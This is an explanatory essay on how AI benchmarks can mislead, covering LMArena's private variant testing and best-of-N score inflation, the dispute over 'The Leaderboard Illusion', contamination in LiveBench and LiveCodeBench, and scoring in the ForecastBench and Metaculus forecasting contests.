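Private testing was common on Arena by late April 2025. Arena announced on April 27 that its users had evaluated more than 400 public models and taken part in more than 300 pre-release tests.

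The researchers suspect that companies had been testing several variants at once for some time. A Gemini model took first place on November 14, 2024, an OpenAI model replaced it on the 20th, and a newer Gemini model retook the lead on the 21st. The researchers argue that Google could hardly have taken the lead twice in a week without testing variants in parallel. These dates are weaker evidence than the direct counts, because Google could also have finished two versions a week apart.

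### Why the best of many scores is too high

Suppose a company tests ten variants that each have a true score of 1,400. Their measured scores will differ because each depends on a limited number of votes. With about 1,200 decisive votes against well-established opponents, a score has a standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) of about 10 points. The highest of the ten scores will be about 1,415 on average, so a company that publishes only that score gains about 15 points without having a better model.

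This is best-of-N selection. The average gain depends on the number of variants:

| Equally good variants tested | Average gain from publishing the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 6 points |
| 3 | 8 points |
| 10 | 15 points |
| 27 | 20 points |
| 50 | 22 points |

The first few variants add the most to the gain. It is also proportional to the standard error, so collecting four times as many votes for each variant would halve the gain.

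A few points can decide which company ranks higher. Suppose company A's variants all have true scores of 1,400, and company B enters a single model with a true score of 1,410. A will outscore B about 24% of the time if it also enters only one model, but about 68% of the time if it publishes the highest-scoring of ten variants.

In practice, variants are rarely equally good. Suppose their true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, while the standard error of each measurement is still 10. The highest scorer out of ten will then appear about 34 points better than the average variant. About four-fifths of that lead will be real and the other 7 points or so will be luck, because most of the variation in measured scores comes from differences between the models.

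*The Leaderboard Illusion* simulated this process with a family of models whose true scores averaged 1,200, but its May 2025 text gives two different results. In a summary of the findings, testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points, while in the description of the simulation, testing 20 raised it by about 50. The two figures cannot come from the same setup, since testing more variants should increase the gain. If the scores followed a bell curve, the first figure would require a standard deviation of about 65 points and the second about 27.

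LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulation's results depended on a spread the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. This is a good reason not to treat either figure as an estimate of what companies gained on the real site. However, the highest of several uncertain scores will be too high on average whatever the spread.

LMArena's own analysis put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which luck alone could plausibly produce. If each of 50 equally good variants received 3,000 decisive votes, the calculation above would give about 14 points, and counting some votes as ties would lower that figure. The researchers' simulation also included real differences between variants, which is one reason its gains were larger.

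### Two copies of the same model

The researchers also tried private testing themselves in March 2025, submitting two copies of Cohere's Aya Vision 8B without telling LMArena they were identical. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them.

LMArena, which gave the lower score as 1,054, replied that the difference was statistical noise because the confidence intervals overlapped. It also complained that the researchers had left out the intervals. The May text includes them, and they extend about 20 points on either side of each score. Two identical models measured with that much uncertainty would score at least 17 points apart about a quarter of the time.

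LMArena was therefore right that the two scores were not evidence of a difference in quality. But this doesn't answer the researchers' criticism, because a company that publishes the score of 1,069 and hides the 1,052 is taking advantage of random variation.

The researchers then submitted two different versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B. Both were candidates for release, and each was slightly better on some benchmarks. They scored 1,059 and 1,097, and nine other models ranked between them. These intervals also overlap slightly, but that doesn't rule out a real difference. If the versions were equally good, a gap of 38 points would occur only about 3% of the time, so they probably did differ. However, the researchers describe the scores as "the extreme ends" of those they obtained, so the typical gap may have been smaller.

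These results also give a rough idea of how much luck could have helped Llama 4. In both experiments, neighboring models on the leaderboard were about four points apart on average. If the spacing on the main leaderboard was similar, the 30 places between Meta's two versions of Maverick would be about 120 points. Choosing the best of 27 equally good variants would gain only about 20 points by chance. Voters probably preferred the version that Meta had tuned for conversation, and the main problem was that people could not download it.

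### Do new votes remove the advantage?

LMArena's strongest argument was that a model keeps collecting votes after its release. Its developer may have chosen the model partly because it was lucky in the pre-release votes, but the new votes did not affect that choice. As they accumulate, the part of its score that came from luck shrinks toward zero.

How quickly a variant loses a rating gain that came from chance depends on what Arena does with the pre-release votes. Suppose the top scorer among 27 equally good variants gains 20 points by chance from 1,200 pre-release votes. If Arena combines old and new votes, the gain will fall to 10 points after 1,200 new votes and to 2 points after 10,800 new votes. If Arena discards the old votes, the gain will disappear immediately, but the new score will be uncertain until enough people have voted.

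In its 2025 reply, LMArena promised to mark a model's score as "provisional" until the model had collected 2,000 votes after its release, but only if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. A developer that had tested exactly ten, the number the researchers found for Google, would be exempt. LMArena also said that it had been announcing scores for pre-release models once they had 2,000 votes. If it combined those votes with 2,000 new ones, half the points gained by chance would remain when it removed the label. For the best of 27 equally strong variants, that would be about 8 points.

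The label also does nothing to lower the score on the day of release, when the company is likely to advertise it.

New votes don't remove the part of the advantage that comes from picking a better model. LMArena argued that they shouldn't, because a benchmark should help developers find their best model, and everyone benefits if they release it. This is a good argument when Arena's voters want the same things as other users. But a company that tests ten versions can choose the one that best suits those voters. If it then ranks above a company that tested only one, its higher rank may partly reflect a better fit to Arena, and new votes from the same kind of visitor would not reveal it.

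### Was private testing open to everyone?

*The Leaderboard Illusion* describes private testing as an unstated policy that favored a few companies. LMArena replied that it had published its rules for unreleased models on March 1, 2024, and that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had capacity to test. It said that larger companies submitted more because they built more models, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for companies such as xAI or OpenAI.

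The paper counts only four private variants from Cohere, which the researchers submitted for the study. LMArena's count includes image models and covers a longer period, which may explain the difference. Either way, LMArena did not refuse to test Cohere's variants.

The researchers have a better case that some developers didn't know they could test several variants. They say that Cohere had not tested any variants privately before the study. LMArena's reply partly supports them, because LMArena promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that every developer could test several variants. Developers who asked seem to have been allowed to do so already, but LMArena had not made that clear to all of them.

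### Unequal access to votes and prompts

Testing more variants also gives a developer more data. A developer that runs a model on its own servers receives every prompt that Arena sends to that model. Cohere collected 5.9% of prompts with one variant and 19.4% with three. A developer whose model runs on another company's servers could request only 20% of the data from its model's battles.

Arena also showed some models much more often than others. On their busiest days in early 2025, individual models from Google and OpenAI took part in up to 34% of battles. The highest share for a single model was 22% for xAI, 17.9% for Meta and 3.3% for Reka. LMArena said it showed the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. This is a reasonable aim for a site that depends on volunteers, but the practice also gives more data to companies that are already ahead.

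The two sides also appeared to disagree about how much data went to open models. LMArena criticized a figure of 8.8% and said the correct share was 40.9%. The May text of *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives 8.9% for 41 fully open-source models and another 29.7% for 83 less open models whose weights people can still download. The two groups together received 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

Proprietary models received the other 61.4% of the data. If all 119 remaining models were proprietary, each received on average about 1.7 times as much data as an open model.

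### Does Arena data help a model win?

The researchers trained three copies of a small Cohere model for the same number of steps. Arena conversations made up 0%, 30% and 70% of their training data, respectively. They compared each copy with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard, a fixed set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, using GPT-4o as the judge.

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Accuracy on MMLU |
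|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, which the paper describes as a relative gain of 112%. Accuracy on the multiple-choice exam MMLU fell slightly, so the extra Arena data did not make the model better in general.

LMArena objected that Arena-Hard has fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result does not show that a model would gain 112% with Arena's voters. The researchers chose Arena-Hard because its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's. But that correlation is for models in general, and a model trained specifically on Arena conversations might gain more with an AI judge than with human voters.

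Arena data would also probably help a leading developer's model less than it helped this small one, because the developer already has many conversations from its own users. The experiment is better evidence that Arena data can help than of how much it helps leading developers.

Receiving prompts from Arena could help a developer in two ways. Some prompts recur, so a model may have seen them in training. Of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January, or 9% including close matches. A developer can also learn what kinds of questions visitors ask. In one set of 33,000 Arena conversations, none mentioned the medieval poet Chaucer, but dozens were about *Star Trek*. A company preparing for Arena would learn to prioritize *Star Trek*, although other users might have different interests.

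### Models that stopped appearing

Arena regularly retires older models from battles. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion*, 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing, with no notice to their developers, while the site's code listed only 47 as retired. These groups add up to 252, so they must overlap, and the number of unannounced retirements must be lower than 205 but at least 158.

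Retirement affected 80% of proprietary models and 88–89% of open ones. The difference is modest, but it left few open models in the battles.

Retiring a model can distort the ranking because its old votes still count after visitors' requests have changed. The share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. A model that was good at those languages but was retired early would have been judged on fewer prompts in them.

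The researchers demonstrated the problem in a simulation with four models and two tasks. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first task, but only 20% of the time on the second. Most early battles used the first task, and most later ones used the second. If D was retired halfway through, B kept its early wins and didn't face D in the later battles. The final ranking of the four models was completely different from the ranking when D stayed.

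The example shows that retiring models can change a ranking, but the researchers designed it to make the effect large. Arena's adjustment for unequal pairings cannot show how a retired model would have handled newer requests.

### What changed by 2026

*The Leaderboard Illusion* made five recommendations. They compare as follows with Arena's policy as of October 2026:

| Recommendation | Arena's policy |
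|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants | Arena must publish the score of any public model it starts testing, but it shares private variants' scores only with their developer |
| Set a public limit on private variants, such as three per developer at a time | A developer may test several variants, subject to the system's capacity |
| Retire equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models | Arena may retire any model, and sets no shares for each group |
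| Choose pairings to reduce uncertainty in the ranking | Public models usually have equal chances of appearing, but Arena may adjust these for the ranking's integrity or visitors' experience |
| List every retired model | Arena keeps a public list of all models retired from battles |

Arena has adopted the recommendation on listing retired models, but its rule for choosing models only partly addresses the complaint about unequal sampling. It has adopted neither of the main proposals on private variants. Its policy limits their total share of the traffic by requiring at least 20% of battles to involve only public models, but one company could still have many more variants than another in the remaining battles.

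Arena has changed its rule on new votes since the 2025 reply. It now marks a score as preliminary if the developer tested the model anonymously before release, even if it tested only one variant. This ends the exemption for companies with ten or fewer variants. But the label now stays until the model has "enough" new votes, and the policy no longer specifies how many.

Some of the wording has also become less specific. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), an April version of the policy, said the site might show new or leading models more often. The October version keeps Arena's right to make adjustments but omits this example. It also omits the statement that developers may choose a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a visitor's question.

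Other rules deal directly with what happened with Llama 4. A company can now get a public score for a model available only on Arena if it meets these conditions:

- It publicly promises to release the model within two weeks of the score.
- It confirms in writing that the model on Arena is identical to the one it will release.
- It keeps the model available to Arena for at least 30 days.

If the released model differs from the one it tested, Arena removes the score until it can test the model again. Meta's experimental version of Maverick would have broken this rule. A company may still tune a model for Arena's voters, as long as it releases that model.

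A limit of three variants would reduce but not remove the advantage from luck. With a standard error of 10 points, the highest-scoring of three equally good variants gains about 8 points, compared with 20 for the highest-scoring of 27. If the limit applied only to variants tested at the same time, a company could still test 27 in nine batches of three.

Publishing every variant's score would help readers more, because they could discount a score that was the best of 27. They could also see whether the variants scored similarly, in which case luck probably explained much of the winner's lead. Companies might object to revealing how their unreleased models performed. Arena could instead publish only the number of variants behind each score, which would reveal less and still allow a rough correction.

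### Selling evaluations to the companies it ranks

In September 2025 Arena announced AI Evaluations, a paid service for "enterprises, model labs, and developers". The model labs are the companies whose products Arena ranks. In June 2026 Arena said its annualized revenue, a projection of yearly revenue at the current rate, had reached $100 million. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) attributes this revenue to the paid evaluation service.

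Investors have also valued this business highly. LMArena announced a $150 million funding round in January 2026 and cited "rapid adoption by AI labs" as a sign of its growth. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reports that another round in October valued the company at $3.1 billion, up from $1.7 billion in January. In its October announcement, quoted in IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), Arena argued that the world needs a neutral third party to test whether AI is safe and behaves as people expect in real use, and said it was beginning to take on this role.

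Arena sells evaluations and also decides how many variants a company may test and which scores stay private. Its customers could dislike stricter rules on either. Selling evaluations does not in itself make the votes less reliable, since visitors don't know which company made a model when they vote. Arena first allowed private testing at least 18 months before it introduced the paid service, so the service cannot explain that decision.

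Outsiders can examine Arena's ranking software and the part of its voting data that it releases. To find out whether paying customers get more private tests than other developers, they would also need a full record of those tests and of Arena's sales.

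## Questions written or settled after the model was built

A model cannot have trained on an answer that did not exist when the model was built. To avoid contamination, some benchmarks therefore keep adding questions from recent sources, while others ask about future events.

### Adding recent questions

LiveBench, which opened in 2024, takes its questions from recent mathematics competitions, research papers, news articles and datasets. It covers mathematics, reasoning, data analysis, language, coding and following instructions. Every question has an objective answer, so software can score the responses. *LiveBench* argues that human or AI judges can introduce serious biases and are unreliable on hard questions.

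According to the UK AI Security Institute's *LiveBench*, which describes a version of the test for other researchers to run, the organizers replace all the questions every six months and delay publishing the newest ones, which keeps developers from training on them. Wohnig and colleagues describe the updates as monthly, which would fit a six-month turnover if each update replaced about a sixth of the questions. They also warn that LiveBench depends on one central team's willingness to keep writing questions. It is unclear whether the team has kept to its schedule in 2026.

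LiveCodeBench collects programming problems from the contest sites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces. According to LLM Stats' *LiveCodeBench v6*, it tests whether a model can write a program, repair a faulty one, work out what a program does and predict the output of a test. The benchmark labels each problem with its publication date, so anyone testing a model can select only problems published after the model's training data ended. Old problems can therefore stay in the collection.

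The dates also help reveal contamination. When LiveCodeBench was introduced in 2024, a DeepSeek model and OpenAI's GPT-4o did considerably worse on problems published after about the time their training data ended. This suggests the models had seen some of the earlier problems. But the later problems could also have been harder, and the ImageNet experiment showed how much a small difference in difficulty can change scores.

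Comparing models with different training dates can separate the two explanations. Suppose one model's training data ends in September and another's ends the following March. On problems published between those dates, the first model scores 15 points lower than on older problems, and the second scores 3 points lower. The newer problems are probably about 3 points harder, and contamination probably explains the other 12 points of the first model's drop.

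LiveCodeBench became saturated even though it added new problems. In Vals AI's *LiveCodeBench* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 leads with 90.52% as of September 1, and the next two models are within about a point of it. Vals AI, which runs benchmarks independently, has stopped testing new models on LiveCodeBench. LLM Stats still ranks 45 models on version 6, whose problems end in spring 2025. Those problems all predate models trained in 2026, so version 6 now works like a static benchmark for them.

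### Submitting forecasts to ForecastBench

With a forecasting question, even the organizer does not know the answer when a team submits. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, asks for probabilities that particular events will happen. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, in *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench*, describe how a team enters:

1. The team emails the organizers, who set up a private folder for its forecasts.
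2. Every two weeks, at midnight UTC, the organizers publish 500 questions that they selected ten days earlier.
3. The team runs its system and uploads a file of forecasts before the end of that day.
4. The organizers publish the forecasts a day later, and score them as the answers become known.
5. After 50 days, the entry joins the main leaderboard, called the Tournament leaderboard.

Half of ForecastBench's questions, called market questions, come from prediction platforms such as Polymarket, where people bet on or forecast events. Software generates the other half, called dataset questions, by filling in templates with data on subjects such as share prices, economic statistics and armed conflicts.

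Teams may use any method that involves a language model, including web searches and combinations of several models, and do not have to publish their code. A separate Baseline leaderboard shows how models perform without such help. The announcement by Bastani and colleagues sets no limit on entries per team, and some teams have several. In July 2026, a team called Torchcast held the top three places on a preliminary leaderboard.

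Market questions can take a long time to settle. Until they do, the platform scores them against the crowd's current forecast, according to the conference presentation *ForecastBench* (2025). A team can therefore get a good provisional score by staying close to the market price, even if that price later turns out to be wrong.

### The Brier score

ForecastBench bases its rankings on the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecasts and what happened. An event counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not. Suppose a model forecasts three events:

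| Forecast | Outcome | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | Happened (1) | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 |
| 60% | Did not happen (0) | (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 |
| 20% | Did not happen (0) | (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 |

The Brier score is the average, about 0.137. Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Forecasters can expect their best Brier score only by reporting their true belief. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper. If a forecaster believes an event has a 70% chance, saying 70% gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Saying 90% gives a worse expected score of 0.25, because the extra penalty if the event does not happen outweighs the benefit if it does.

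Brier scores are hard to interpret, however. When the Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* appeared, the best human forecasters scored 0.086 and the best AI systems 0.103, but most readers would have little idea how large that gap is. To make scores easier to read, the institute introduced the Brier Index, which is 1 minus the square root of the Brier score, expressed as a percentage. According to Epoch AI, 100% is perfect, 50% matches an uninformed guess and 0% is as wrong as possible. The model in the table would get 63%.

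A reader pointed out that the index is not strictly proper, and the Forecasting Research Institute acknowledged the error. On a single question, someone who believes an event has a 70% chance can expect an index of 58% by forecasting 70%, but an index of 70% by forecasting 100%. The institute says this does not affect its ranking. Taking the square root of an average Brier score does not change the order of the entrants, so a team that wants the lowest average still has reason to forecast honestly.

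### Adjusting for difficulty

Entrants who join ForecastBench at different times answer different questions. A forecaster can get a good Brier score just by answering easy ones, such as whether the sun will rise tomorrow.

Item response theory, which Sung and colleagues used to separate skill from difficulty in adversarial questions, can also be used to adjust for differences in difficulty between question sets. Suppose model A scores 0.10 on the March questions and model B scores 0.14 on the June questions, where lower is better. A third model scored 0.12 in March and 0.18 in June, so the June questions were apparently harder by 0.06. Subtracting 0.06 from B's score gives 0.08, which makes B the better forecaster. With many models and questions, software finds the skill and difficulty estimates that best fit all the scores.

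This method assumes that a harder set of questions is harder for every model by about the same amount. If the third model was bad at the subjects that came up in June, the adjustment would give B too much credit.

For market questions, ForecastBench can judge difficulty by how well the market price predicted the outcome. Comparing a system's score with the price's score is also a simple test of whether the system adds anything, since any team could just copy the price. According to *The copier line*, 442 of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench scored worse than the market price they were shown, and none demonstrably beat it. Even if all 527 were exactly as good as the market, a standard 5% test would pick out about 26 of them as better by chance.

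The same analysis found that the published index isn't comparable across dates. The best human forecasters' difficulty-adjusted score had not changed since July 2024, but their index fell by 4.7 points in four months because the reference value used for rescaling had changed. Dynascores had a similar problem, since a model's score could change when other models were added.

A more reliable method is to have two systems answer the same questions and compare their scores on each one. FutureSearch, a company that builds forecasting systems, points out that the uncertainty in a single system's Brier score mostly reflects how hard the questions were. When the company compared its own system with Claude Opus 4.8 this way, its system led by 0.010. The lead was small, but the confidence interval excluded zero by a wide margin.

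### Models and superforecasters

ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best came from the company Cassi AI, followed by entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system searches for recent information, gets forecasts from several models, and has another model review their reasoning before it produces a final probability.

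AI systems had already matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May. By July, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard, which uses only dataset questions. Models have an advantage on these questions because they can look up extensive past data and calculate how often similar events have happened. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions, which was more surprising because these often concern unusual events with little past data.

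The statistical tests behind these claims do not show that the systems are equally good. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the observed one would occur by chance about 41% of the time. This result is compatible with equal accuracy, but also with a modest lead for either side.

The human scores also date from mid-2024. Superforecasters answered one set of questions then, and AI systems have since answered different ones, so the comparison depends entirely on the difficulty adjustment. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* makes this criticism and reports that superforecasters led on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result. Its figures also conflict with the July standings, probably because they come from a different date. But its point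 about the adjustment is sound, and the Forecasting Research Institute lists the same problem among its caveats. The institute planned to collect new human forecasts in the fall of 2026.

### Metaculus's bot contests

Metaculus, a website where people forecast events, has run contests for AI forecasting bots since 2024, and these are now part of its FutureEval benchmark. Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) puts the prizes at $175,000 a year. The main contest runs three times a year, with a $50,000 prize pool and 300–500 questions. A smaller contest, MiniBench, has about 60 automatically written questions every two weeks and a $1,000 prize pool.

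A developer connects a bot to Metaculus through an API, and the bot submits its own forecasts as questions open. Typical questions in spring 2026 were how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file to go public by mid-March. Unlike Dynaboard, Metaculus does not receive or run the model. Its *Spring 2026 AI Forecasting Benchmark Series* requires each bot to explain its reasoning in a comment with every forecast. Developers must also share their code or a description of how the bot works, and let staff inspect the code.

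No person may influence a bot's forecasts. Under the rules of the first contest, in 2024, Metaculus let developers improve their bots during the contest and test them on closed questions. But they could not look at a bot's forecast on an open question and then change the bot, because that would let them substitute their own judgment for the bot's. Each question stayed open for 24 hours, and only the bot's last forecast counted.

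In 2024, each person or team could enter only one bot. The spring 2026 rules allowed "one prize-eligible bot per user", which appears to let users run other bots that cannot win money. Metaculus's general contest rules are stricter. Anyone who enters a contest more than once, including through a second email address, loses all their entries unless that contest has its own rule (Metaculus, 2025).

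In spring 2026, two bots under the name of the forecasting company Preseen finished second and fifth. Metaculus itself ran 62 of the 173 bots, mostly to compare models, and those 62 did not compete for the prizes.

Metaculus (2026) also lets developers join late. A bot gains points by doing better than the others and loses them by doing worse, so a new bot starts with zero points, in the middle of the leaderboard. The final ranking uses each bot's total, not its average, so bots that answer more questions have more chances to gain points. Preseen-Chestnut had almost the same average as Preseen-Atlas in the spring, but finished three places lower because it had answered about 228 questions and Atlas had answered 290. Metaculus accepts this because a high average on a few questions may just be luck.

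### Bots against professionals

To compare bots with people, Metaculus pays ten professional forecasters to answer some of the same questions, and hides their forecasts from the bots. It then compares the ten best bots, as a team, with the ten professionals. On yes/no questions, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts.

Using the same questions to choose the best bots and to compare them with people would favor lucky bots. In *Comparing forecasting track records for AI benchmarking* (2024), Metaculus proposed choosing the bot team first and then making a single comparison. In spring 2026 it picked the team using questions that only bots had answered, and compared the team with people on the 99 questions both had answered. This works like WMT's second hidden test set, because luck on the first group of questions does not carry over to the second.

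Metaculus compares the teams with a logarithmic score instead of the Brier score. On a yes/no question, the bot team's head-to-head score is 100 × ln(*b*/*p*), where *b* and *p* are the probabilities that the bots and the professionals gave the actual outcome. If the bots gave it 80% and the professionals gave it 90%, the bots score about −12. If both teams gave it the same probability, the bots score zero.

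| Contest | Bot team's average score | Statistically clear win for professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) lists the summer figure and the earlier ones. If the professionals gave an event an 80% chance, a score of −20 would correspond to the bots giving it about 65%, and a score of −0.26 to their giving it 79.8%. The bots have clearly improved since mid-2025, but the change between spring and summer 2026 is too small to mean much.

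Individual professionals still do better than most bots. Nine of the ten professionals beat every bot in the spring, and four did in the summer. Combining the bots' forecasts helped only when the weaker bots were left out. In the summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals.

The results also depend on much more than the underlying model. Metaculus gives its own bots nearly the same prompt every season, so differences between them mostly reflect the models. One of these simple bots won outright in early 2025, but none reached the top ten in spring 2026. That season's winner, GreeneiBot2, used several research services at once and combined the results of repeated runs, according to its developer. Among the bots with the standard prompt, one using GPT-5.1 came first with an average of 11.32, and one using the newer GPT-5.2 came third with 8.62, although their confidence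 intervals overlapped.

Bots can also enter the Metaculus Cup, the site's most popular contest for people, though they can't win prizes. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported that AI systems held five of the top ten places on August 20, including first. De Neufville works with Preseen, one of the competing companies. AI systems took the top two places when the contest ended in September, according to *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (AFP, 2026).

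### Problems that new questions do not solve

Most forecasting contests have too few questions to separate close competitors. In spring 2026, with 99 shared questions, the 95% confidence interval for the bot team's score ran from −4.87 to 2.37. The summer result was even less certain. Wilson gives a p-value of 0.935, so the true gap could easily have been six points in either direction. Showing that a gap of 0.26 was real would take roughly 600 times as many questions.

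Adding questions helps less if their answers depend on the same events. One sharp fall in the stock market could settle dozens of questions about share prices the same way and make a model that predicted the fall look better than it was.

Results also arrive slowly. An entry joins ForecastBench's main leaderboard after 50 days. It appears on the preliminary leaderboard after about ten days, but that one leaves out market questions. Metaculus stopped opening questions for its spring contest in mid-April, and the main analysis, *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026), appeared on September 2. By then, developers had released much stronger models than most of the spring bots had used.

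Testing a new model on old forecasting questions doesn't avoid the wait for results, because the model may have learned the answers in training. Unlike on Dynabench, each new model has to start with new questions. Organizers can ask about events that are only days away, but a model that forecasts those well may not forecast well a year ahead.

The winner of a contest with many entrants usually owes part of its score to luck, for the same reason that the best of many private variants looks too strong on Arena. GreeneiBot2 won the spring contest with an average of 18.90, against 18.25 for the runner-up, and the confidence interval around each was several points wide. An entry limit stops one team from getting extra chances, but luck can still raise the top score when a hundred teams enter.

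Prizes can also weaken the incentive to forecast honestly. A strictly proper score rewards forecasters, on average, for reporting their true beliefs, but a developer who cares only about finishing first may do better by taking risks. Suppose 100 bots are equally skilled, and one overstates the probability that share prices will rise. It will probably finish near the top if they do and near the bottom if they don't, while a bot that reports its actual estimate is more likely to finish in the middle. Metaculus spreads its prizes over many places according to performance, which reduces this problem but may not remove it.

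Developers can also learn what kinds of questions a contest usually includes. After the contest in the second quarter of 2025, Metaculus found that successful developers reviewed their bots' reasoning on past questions and improved their prompts for later ones. The rules allow this, and MiniBench exists partly to give developers quick feedback. ForecastBench publishes its old questions and results, and its dataset questions use the same templates each time. A team could learn, for example, how often a certain type of question has the answer "no" and adjust its system to match.

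Some of this is ordinary forecasting skill, since good forecasters also study how often similar events have happened. But a system tuned to one contest's questions may do worse on questions a government or company would ask. ForecastBench planned to update its dataset questions in the fall of 2026 and to add quantile questions, which require a range of possible values instead of the probability of a single event. Those changes would show how much of the leading systems' skill carries over to questions they were not tuned for.
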